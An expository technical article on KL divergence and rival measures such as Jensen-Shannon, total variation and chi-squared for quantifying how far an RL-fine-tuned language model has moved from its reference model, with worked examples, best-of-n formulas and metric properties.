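# KL divergence and other measures of how far a fine-tuned policy has moved from its reference model

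## What is being measured: a policy, its reference model and the gap between them

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a non-negative number that measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. People who train language models use it to measure how far fine-tuning by reinforcement learning has moved a model from the one they started with. Many researchers also interpret it as the amount of optimisation they have applied. Other measures could be used instead, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation, chi-squared divergence and distances between the two models' weights. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

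### The training set-up

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to every possible response, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses. The usual symbol for a policy is π, and π(y) is the probability of response y, with the prompt left implicit.

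The best-known kind of RL fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking annotators which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A newer variant scores responses by checking their answers, for instance whether a maths result is correct.

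Before that last step, the developers set aside a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, π_ref. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it is either the instruction-tuned model or the pretrained base model. Lambert says it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the RL run. A measurement of how far a policy has moved therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference model was used.

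Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want but usually can't compute. People study how far a policy has moved mainly because these two rewards can differ. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and according to Huang and colleagues, the policy may drift away from responses like those towards ones that are scored wrongly. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

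A policy that moves away from its reference model can also lose abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on maths, chemistry or tool use and counted a drop in its scores on unrelated benchmarks as forgetting. Some runs also fail outright. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, sudden changes of language, large numbers of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

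### KL divergence and its two directions

The version of KL in general use for RL fine-tuning is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the number of times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model did. To get the KL, draw a response from the policy, take the logarithm of its density ratio, and average over many draws. Responses that have become likelier contribute positive terms and those that have become rarer contribute negative ones. The average cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. With many prompts, researchers average once more over the prompts.

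Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms are 0.588 and −1.609, so the KL is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.368.

Swapping the two models gives KL(π_ref || π), which inverts the ratio and averages over the reference model's responses. In the same example, it is about 0.511. Lambert explains that KL(π || π_ref) is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model put little, while KL(π_ref || π) grows when the policy puts little probability on responses that were likely under the reference model.

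In this field, KL(π || π_ref) is called the reverse KL and KL(π_ref || π) the forward KL. Plain "KL" nearly always means reverse KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use these names in *Beyond Reverse KL* and describe reverse KL as the default choice. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, find that most practical implementations use it. Statistics texts sometimes call the opposite direction "reverse", so checking the order of the arguments is safer than relying on the name.

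A second confusion arises because a KL divergence may compare the policy with something other than its reference model. Lambert also shows that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, minimises a forward KL, and that RL minimises a reverse KL. Both KLs compare the model being trained with a target, not with the starting model. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution behind the examples; in RL, it is the policy with the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty.

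### Nats, tokens and whole responses

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A KL of one nat corresponds to a density ratio of e, about 2.7, averaged on the logarithmic scale. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, gives a sense of scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats from the reference model and best-of-60,000 at about 10.

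Those figures are for whole responses. A model generates a response token by token, and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio between two models is therefore also a sum over tokens. If every response is 200 tokens long, a whole-response KL of 10 nats averages 0.05 nats per token. At the same per-token average, responses twice as long would have a whole-response KL of 20 nats.

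Papers report KL per token or per response, and some use both. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the KL between two policies as an average over the states a policy passes through, which for a language model are the points where it picks the next token. Its worked example instead calculates KL for a whole response. The example policy copies Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and otherwise prints one bizarre string, whose log-probability under Llama 2-chat is about −1,340. The KL is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340), or 13.35 nats. Dividing by the 133 tokens of the text gives 0.1 nats per token.

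Software often handles the response level and the token level together. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses. This sum is usually infeasible to compute, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes, so practitioners estimate it from samples.

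### Yardstick and penalty

Researchers put a divergence to two uses. As a yardstick, it reports how far a policy has moved. As a penalty, it enters the training objective and makes movement costly:

maximise the average of r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the policy's responses,

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the price. The average of the second term is β times the reverse KL.

KL can serve as a training penalty or as a measurement, and either use can occur without the other. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their RL runs and still plotted the results against KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, then measured the forward KL of the finished models. Best-of-n involves no training, so there is nothing to penalise, but its responses still have a well-defined KL from the reference model's. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic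 Forgetting* (2026) uses KL in both ways, with a penalty in the loss and plots of safety and helpfulness scores against KL from the base model. Some developers connect the two uses by adjusting β during training to keep the measured KL near a target, a practice Kwa and colleagues mention.

Measuring how far a policy has moved and penalizing that movement during training have different requirements. A measurement should be comparable across models that were produced in different ways, and it can be slow to compute if researchers take it only once. A penalty has to be fast enough to compute at every update, and it affects training through its slope, which is how much the penalty grows when the policy moves slightly further. KL and its square root, for example, are equally good for ranking policies because they always put them in the same order. As penalties they differ, because the square root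 rises far more steeply near zero and so penalizes the first small step more heavily.

### The rival measures

Most of the alternatives belong to one family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio, and average under the reference model:

D_f(π || π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The result is an f-divergence. Setting f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. An f-divergence is never negative, and if f is strictly convex at 1, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) sets out the general theory.

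The largest possible value of an f-divergence is f(0) plus the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The first term comes from responses the policy has dropped altogether, and the second comes from responses the reference model would never give. Only the second term is infinite for reverse KL, and only the first is infinite for forward KL.

The table shows each measure applied to the yes/no example. Here m is the equal mixture of the two distributions, θ is a model's weights, and h is its activations, the internal values it computes while reading a text.

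| Measure | Formula | Range | Example | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Σ π log(π/π_ref) | 0 to ∞ | 0.368 | Average log density ratio over the policy's responses |
| Forward KL | Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π) | 0 to ∞ | 0.511 | The same with the models exchanged |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | ½ Σ π log(π/m) + ½ Σ π_ref log(π_ref/m) | 0 to log 2 (0.693) | 0.102 | Mean KL from each model to their mixture |
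| Total variation (TV) | ½ Σ abs(π − π_ref) | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | Largest difference in probability for any event |
| Chi-squared | Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)² | 0 to ∞ | 0.64 | Variance of the density ratio under the reference model |
| Largest density ratio | max π/π_ref | 1 to ∞ | 1.8 | The response whose probability grew by the greatest factor |
| Weight distance | e.g. length of θ − θ_ref | 0 to ∞ | – | How far the parameters moved |
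| Activation distance | e.g. average length of h − h_ref | 0 to ∞ | – | How far the internal representations moved |

The first five measures are f-divergences. The largest density ratio depends on a single extreme response, and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of infinite order (Sason and Verdú). The measures in the last two rows require access to the model's internals and have no single standard formula, because the user must choose which weights or layers to include and how to scale them. They also measure change in those internals rather than in the distribution of responses. Best-of-n changes no weights, so its weight distance is zero however much the responses change.

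Papers scale these measures differently. Sason and Verdú define TV and JS at twice the values in the table, so their TV runs up to 2. Wang et al. and Wu et al. double JS but keep the usual TV. Huang et al. halve chi-squared. These differences don't affect the ordering of models, but a number copied from one paper into another can be off by a factor of two.

### What would make a measure a distance

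In mathematics, a distance, or metric, must meet three conditions. It is zero only between identical objects. It is symmetric, so the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. For three checkpoints of a training run, the distance from the first to the third is therefore at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third.

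A measure can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Sason and Verdú note that Marton's divergence obeys the triangle inequality but is not symmetric, while the Bhattacharyya distance is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality. Papers on fine-tuning often speak of "KL distance", a phrase Lambert calls colloquial. One reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance is that it is not symmetric. In the example above, it was 0.368 in one direction and 0.511 in the other.

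### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence about these measures is mathematical. A proof holds wherever its assumptions do, so its relevance to real models depends largely on whether they meet those assumptions. Kwa and colleagues, for example, prove results that depend on how often a reward model makes extreme errors, and they separately investigate how often real reward models make them.

Nobody can compute what people really want, so some experiments use a known true reward instead. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, which let them measure the true reward at any KL. Such experiments can trace over-optimisation directly, but they cannot establish that human judges would behave like the gold model.

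Other researchers change the penalty and keep the rest of the training fixed, as Wang and colleagues do with several f-divergences. They can then compare the finished models to see how each penalty affects reward and the variety of responses. This design does not test whether the same divergence is a good measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference model.

To study forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings and looked for a quantity that predicts how much ability each one lost. A measure that closely fits the losses is useful for prediction, but a further experiment that alters how far the policy moves from its reference model is needed to argue that this movement causes the loss.

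Finally, one can look at what training software computes and what papers report as KL. This shows what a published figure means and whether two figures are comparable, but not which measure people ought to use.

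## The mathematical case for KL as the amount of optimisation

### How KL became the standard

KL penalties came to generative models from control theory. In KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, an agent collects reward and is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to recurrent networks that generated melodies, or molecules as strings of characters. They kept a frozen copy of each trained network, rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory or producing drug-like molecules, and penalised it for its KL divergence from the frozen one. They wanted the network to keep what it had learned from data because hand-written rewards are incomplete. Rules of harmony, for example, don't define a good tune.

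In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on logs of earlier conversations, without trying out new replies. This kind of training tends to overrate words that the logs barely cover, so they added a KL penalty to keep the chatbot near a pretrained model. The penalty has two terms, one that rewards words that are likely under the pretrained model and one that rewards variety.

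Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, using a reward model learned from human choices. They wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid. In their style tasks it also had to keep the text coherent, because they asked annotators to judge only style. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, so they were hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore also set a KL budget, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and let β rise or fall by at most 2% per update to reach it.

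Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also used KL to measure optimisation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained summarisation policies at a range of β values and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. As KL increased, quality first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to only 0.001. KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically under 0.1 units of reward, and they wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They still plotted training against KL and found that reward rose roughly in line with its square root. This is expected for small changes to a policy, because reward grows in proportion to the change and KL in proportion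 to its square. The same square root appears in proven limits on how much reward can increase for a given KL.

Each of these groups cited an earlier one for the penalty, so they chose KL partly because earlier work had used it. The mathematical case for KL rests on four results about selection, reward, tokens and best-of-n.

### Selection costs log(1/q)

Suppose someone draws responses from the reference model and discards them until one passes a test, which a single response passes with probability q. Failing responses now have probability zero. Passing responses keep their relative proportions, so each has π(y) = π_ref(y)/q. Every response that this policy can give therefore has the same density ratio, 1/q, and the average of its logarithm is

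KL(π || π_ref) = log(1/q).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for the case where the test is a minimum reward. Keeping one response in two gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, or one bit. Keeping one in a thousand gives 6.91 nats, and one in a million gives 13.82. The divergences add when one selection follows another. If half the responses pass one test and a tenth of those pass a second, the total is log 2 + log 10 = log 20.

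No policy that always passes the test can have a lower KL. Write π_A for the reference model restricted to passing responses. On those responses π_ref = q π_A, so for any policy π that gives only passing responses,

KL(π || π_ref) = KL(π || π_A) + log(1/q),

and the first term on the right is never negative. This gives a KL figure a concrete meaning. A policy at 5 nats cannot always do something that the reference model does less than once in 148 tries, because e⁵ is about 148.

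The number of attempts also gives an estimate of the KL. If the first passing response is draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this sum averages exactly log(1/q), so we can estimate the KL without knowing q.

Changes unrelated to the reward also raise KL, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a KL of log(1/q) doesn't show that anyone selected for reward. It doesn't show uniform selection either. Kwa and colleagues built a policy to copy Llama 2-chat 99% of the time, and its KL is 13.35 nats, the same as that of a policy that keeps only one response in about 630,000.

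### The cheapest way to raise the average reward

A hard test is usually a wasteful way to raise the average reward. The policy that reaches a given average at the lowest reverse KL is the exponential tilt,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A large β barely tilts the reference model, and a small one concentrates the policy on the best responses.

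To see why the tilt is cheapest, take any policy π and compute its KL from π*. The logarithm of π* is log π_ref + r/β − log Z, so

KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − (average r under π)/β + log Z.

Now compare π with the tilt when both have the same average reward. Writing the equation once for π and once for π* itself, where the left side is zero, and subtracting gives

KL(π || π_ref) = KL(π* || π_ref) + KL(π || π*).

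Any other policy with the same average reward as a tilt has a larger KL from the reference model, and the difference is exactly that policy's KL from the tilt. For every average reward between the reference model's and the maximum, some β gives a tilt with that average.

Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the target average reward is 1.5. The tilted policy reaches this target with β of about 1.2 and probabilities 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.197 nats. A policy that drops the worst response and chooses equally between the other two also averages 1.5, but its KL divergence is log 1.5, or 0.405 nats.

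Multiplying the equation for KL(π || π*) by −β shows that the usual training objective, average reward minus β times KL, equals a constant minus β KL(π || π*), so the tilt π* maximises this objective too. Ziegler and colleagues used this to check how well their training worked. On a task with a known reward, they approximated the tilt by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β), to estimate the best achievable reward at each KL. Their policies fell well short of it after two million training episodes, and longer training closed most of the gap. At high KL the check needed too much computation because too few samples from the reference model score high enough.

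Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilt is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then variational inference, the standard method of approximating a posterior by minimising KL from it. In their view, this explains why the penalty is needed. Pure reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The Bayesian reading also covers yes-or-no requirements. If the evidence is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, the posterior is the reference model restricted to acceptable responses, and its KL from the reference is log(1/q), where q is the reference model's probability of giving an acceptable response.

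This interpretation is still in use, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories of an agent. It applies only when the objective contains the penalty, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 10*, and many recent training recipes omit the penalty. Korbak and colleagues concede that the interpretation doesn't explain the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues found, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β. They also cite a method that minimises forward KL to a target distribution and performs about as well. This supports aiming at a target distribution, but not using reverse KL in particular to reach it.

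The tilted policy reaches a given expected reward with the least KL, but this is a partly circular argument for KL because it already uses KL to measure movement. Another divergence would have its own minimising policy. For anyone who has already chosen KL, the result does provide a clean benchmark, since the distance between a trained policy and the best possible trade-off is itself a KL.

### Adding up over tokens

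In symbols, the sum of log-ratios over a response's tokens is

log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)],

where y_t is token number t and y_<t is everything before it. To get the KL, average both sides over responses from the policy. For each position, hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token, which gives the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the preceding texts that the policy writes. The result is the chain rule:

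KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_t average over y_<t from π of KL(π(· | y_<t) || π_ref(· | y_<t)).

A KL of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 400-token response. By the selection result, that is the same KL as keeping only one in 485 million of the reference model's responses. A change too small to notice in any single word can therefore add up to a policy whose complete responses the reference model would almost never produce.

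The chain rule lets a trainer penalise movement token by token and still penalise the whole-response KL. Jaques and colleagues already wrote their 2016 objective this way, as a sum of rewards and log-ratios along the sequence. The two penalties are equal only when the text is sampled from the policy. Summing next-token KLs over a fixed set of human-written texts gives a number that may be useful but is not KL(π || π_ref). The policy may have learned to write openings that never occur in those texts, and the sum would miss whatever it does after them.

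The total KL also doesn't show where in the text the policy changed. A policy could get all 20 nats from a first word that is extremely unlikely under the reference model, then continue exactly as the reference model would. A policy that shifts the probabilities of every word slightly could have the same total.

### Best-of-n: the formula and its correction

Best-of-n is the one common method whose KL people routinely calculate from a formula instead of estimating from log-probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote without proof, and Gao and colleagues used it for all their best-of-n results.

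The derivation replaces each response by its rank u, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two draws ever tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the reference model. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its density is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, and since the reference density is 1, this is also the density ratio. The KL is the average of

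log(n uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) log u

over the winning ranks. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n it is about one nat less than the KL divergence from keeping only the top 1/n of responses, because the best of n draws sometimes falls outside that group. The best of 1,000 draws, for example, is in the top thousandth about 63% of the time. The reward's scale doesn't affect the result, because only the ordering of responses matters.

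The density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ is also an exponential tilt, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore raises the average logarithm of the rank as much as any policy with the same KL can. This helps to explain why it does well in comparisons that plot reward against KL. Beirami and colleagues measured success by win rate, the chance of outscoring a fresh response from the reference model. In small worked examples, they found that best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL, and beat discarding responses below a threshold.

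They also proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Real responses are discrete, so a response with probability p occupies an interval of ranks of width p. The derivation counts a shift towards the upper end of that interval as movement, even though every rank in it corresponds to the same text. Merging those ranks cannot increase the KL.

The simplest case has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n gives the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n becomes, the policy can at most always give the good response, and by the selection result, the KL divergence of such a policy from the reference model is log 2.

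| n | Formula | True KL with two equally likely responses | Estimator of Beirami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In general, the true KL cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of the highest-scoring response. Once n is much larger than 1/p, the true KL stays near that limit while the formula keeps rising.

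The formula is accurate when repeated responses are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model are identical. To guarantee an error under 0.01 nats, that probability must be below 0.0004 for n = 4 and below about 5 in a billion for n = 1,000. The bound is cautious. When responses are equally likely, their plots show only a small error as long as n is well below the number of responses. Repeats are usually unlikely for long open-ended answers but not for short factual ones. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave too high a value at n of about 20.

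Their replacement uses one extra piece of information, the reference model's probability ε of the winning response. The estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) log [(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε],

averaged over repeated runs of best-of-n. It amounts to assuming that the winner is the highest-scoring response of all, with its whole probability ε in one piece, and that everything below it is finely divided. The second term covers runs in which at least one draw hits that response, and the first covers the rest. When nε is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula. When nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), the cost of selecting that single response.

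The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that on average it also never falls below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. The estimate can be noisy when the best responses are rare. In one test, the top three of 200 responses had probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The true KL rose in steps as n became large enough for each of them to turn up, and the estimate depended heavily on which ones a particular run had sampled.

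For published comparisons, the direction of the formula's error matters more than its size. The formula can only overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, their RL policies were farther from the reference model in KL than best-of-n was, although people judged the summaries to be of similar quality. Correcting the formula could only increase that difference in KL.

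### What other f-divergences share

If responses from the reference model pass a test with probability q and we keep only those that pass, any f-divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference is q f(1/q) + (1 − q) f(0). For a given f, this depends only on q.

| Share of responses kept | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
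| 1 in 2 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 | 0.689 | 0.999 | ∞ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 | 0.693 | 0.999999 | ∞ |

All of these measures except forward KL rank the three cases in the same order. Only reverse KL has a value for successive selections that equals the sum of its values for each one. The logarithm of the largest density ratio also equals log(1/q) here, so additivity under selection is not unique to KL.

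Best-of-n also has a closed form under other f-divergences. The same caveat applies, since merging ranks can't raise any of them. Chi-squared is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 499 for n = 1,000. Forward KL is n − 1 − log n, or about 992 for the same n, compared with 5.91 for reverse KL. Forward KL is so large because best-of-1,000 makes most of the reference model's ordinary responses extremely rare.

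The policy that reaches a given average reward with the least divergence depends on which divergence is used. Minimising KL multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that rises exponentially with reward, while minimising chi-squared gives a factor that rises linearly and is cut off at zero. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the linear policy has probabilities 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583 and the same average reward as the exponential tilt. Its chi-squared divergence is lower (0.375 against 0.394), but its KL is higher (0.211 against 0.197).

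The chain rule sets KL apart most clearly. Forward KL has one too, with the averages taken over the reference model's text, but chi-squared, Jensen-Shannon and total variation don't add up over tokens. Suppose a response has 400 independent tokens, each with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, which for small changes corresponds to a KL of about 0.05 nats. The KL for the whole response is then about 20 nats, while the chi-squared is 1.1⁴⁰⁰ − 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, and Jensen-Shannon cannot exceed 0.693 nats.

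## Why KL is not a distance, and what Jensen-Shannon divergence repairs

KL adds up over the tokens of a response, but not over the stages of a training run. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a checkpoint halfway through training gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the final policy gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each half of the run shifts 0.4 of the probability from the first response to the second. Yet the two halves have different KLs, and the KL between the final policy and the reference model is twice their sum.

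### Asymmetry and the triangle inequality

KL is asymmetric, as the yes/no example showed, because its two directions weight the same changes differently. Here KL(halfway || reference) is 0.51 nats, while KL(reference || halfway) is 0.37. The biggest change is in the second response, which is five times likelier under the halfway checkpoint than under the reference model. The checkpoint gives that response half the time, so the change gets a weight of 0.5 when we average over the checkpoint's responses. The reference model gives it one time in ten, so the weight is only 0.1 when we average over the reference model's responses.

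KL(final || halfway) is 0.37 nats. Adding KL(halfway || reference) gives 0.88 nats, but KL(final || reference) is 1.76 nats. KL therefore violates the triangle inequality, which every metric satisfies: the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

| Measure | Reference to halfway | Halfway to final | Sum of the legs | Reference to final | Triangle inequality holds here |
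|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.879 | 1.758 | No |
| Square root of KL | 0.715 | 0.607 | 1.321 | 1.326 | No |
| JS | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.203 | 0.368 | No |
| Square root of JS | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.638 | 0.607 | Yes |
| TV | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Hellinger distance | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.919 | 0.894 | Yes |
| Log of largest density ratio | 1.609 | 0.588 | 2.197 | 2.197 | Yes |

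The Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, √(Σ (√π − √π_ref)²).

JS is symmetric, but like KL it fails the triangle inequality. Squared distances fail it in the same way. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a ruler, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Taking the square root fixes this for squared distances and for JS. The square root of KL still narrowly fails in this example and can fail badly in others. The logarithm of the largest density ratio always satisfies the triangle inequality, because the ratio of P to R is the ratio of P to Q times the ratio of Q to R, but it isn't symmetric.

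### What the square root repairs

*A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) and *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces* (Österreicher and Vajda, 2003) both prove that the square root of JS, up to a constant factor, is a metric. The second paper's proof covers a family of divergences that also includes squared Hellinger distance and TV.

The proof compares JS with the Hellinger distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality because it is a Euclidean distance. The square root of a symmetric f-divergence is a metric if the ratio (1 − √t)² / f(t) never increases as t goes from 0 to 1, where (1 − √t)² is the function that defines squared Hellinger distance. For JS at twice its usual scale, this ratio falls from 1.44 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, so the square root of JS is a metric.

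TV satisfies the triangle inequality without a square root, and its constant multiples are the only other f-divergences that do. Vajda's proof in *On Metric Divergences of Probability Measures* uses the same kind of example as above, with two mirror-image distributions and the point halfway between them. By convexity, the divergence between either distribution and the midpoint is at most half the divergence between the two distributions. The triangle inequality requires the two halfway divergences to add up to at least the full divergence, so each must be exactly half of it. This can hold for every such pair only if f is a straight line on each side of 1, and a symmetric divergence with such an f is a multiple of TV.

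KL is harder to turn into a metric, because no power of it is symmetric. Adding its two directions gives a symmetric measure, Jeffreys divergence, but no power of that obeys the triangle inequality in general, because Jeffreys divergence has no upper limit. For any unbounded symmetric f-divergence, there are two distributions with infinite divergence between them and a third at a finite divergence from both. Raising these values to a positive power leaves the infinite one infinite and the finite ones finite, so the triangle inequality still fails. A power of a symmetric f-divergence can therefore be a metric only if the divergence is bounded.

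The Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the square root of the divergence, so its output is easy to misread. For the reference model and final policy above, it returns 0.607, while the divergence is 0.368.

### When the axioms matter

Symmetry matters when neither model is a natural starting point for the other. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares next-token distributions before and after RL, and uses JS partly to avoid choosing a direction. It also uses JS because the measure has an upper limit, which stops a few extreme tokens from dominating an average, and because it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. Such zeros are common because sampling software often discards unlikely tokens. If the trained model gives a token a 1% chance and the software has cut it from the base model's list,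 reverse KL is infinite, but the token adds only about 0.0035 to JS.

*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (Xiang, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a related argument for JS, as part of a method for training models that read images and text. A frozen copy of the model receives each question with a hint, and the model in training receives only the question. On failed answers, the loss pulls the trained model's token distribution towards the frozen copy's. Xiang and colleagues prefer JS because a one-way KL could bias the match, particularly when the frozen copy is very confident.

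The triangle inequality matters when comparing fine-tuned models. Suppose a reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often. One team trains it to say "yes" all but once in a million times, and another trains it to say "no" just as often. Each policy is about 0.69 nats from the reference model, yet the KL between the two policies is 13.8 nats. Each policy's KL from the reference model therefore gives no useful limit on the KL between them. With the square root of JS, each policy is 0.464 from the reference model, so the two can be at most 0.929 apart, and they are actually 0.833 apart.

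KL violates the triangle inequality, which matters when someone adds up movement over several rounds of training. Consider a response that the reference model gives once in a billion times. A first round of training raises its probability to 1%, and a second raises it to 99%. The first round has a KL of only 0.15 nats and the second 4.5, but the final policy is 20.5 nats from the original reference model. The square roots of these KLs also violate the inequality, since 0.39 + 2.12 is far below 4.52. A developer who reported only the KL from the previous version would greatly understate how far the policy had moved from the original.

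*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), for example, uses a moving average of the policy as its reference, so a small KL from that reference is weak evidence of a small KL from the original model.

With a metric, the sum of the distances moved in each round is always an upper limit on the total distance from the starting policy. If each of 20 rounds moves the policy by at most 0.02 in the square root of JS, the total is at most 0.4, and JS itself is at most 0.16. If only KL was recorded, Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), gives a similar limit on total variation (TV). Twenty rounds of 0.001 nats each correspond to a TV of at most 0.0224 per round, or 0.447 in all. This means KL can be summed over the tokens within each round, then converted to TV to get a limit across rounds. If the rounds are large, though, that limit soon exceeds 1, the maximum possible TV, and becomes useless.

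Comparing one policy with one fixed reference model requires neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality, because the direction is chosen once and there is no third model. A plot of reward against KL(π || π_ref) is therefore legitimate even though KL is not a metric, provided every point uses the same reference and direction.

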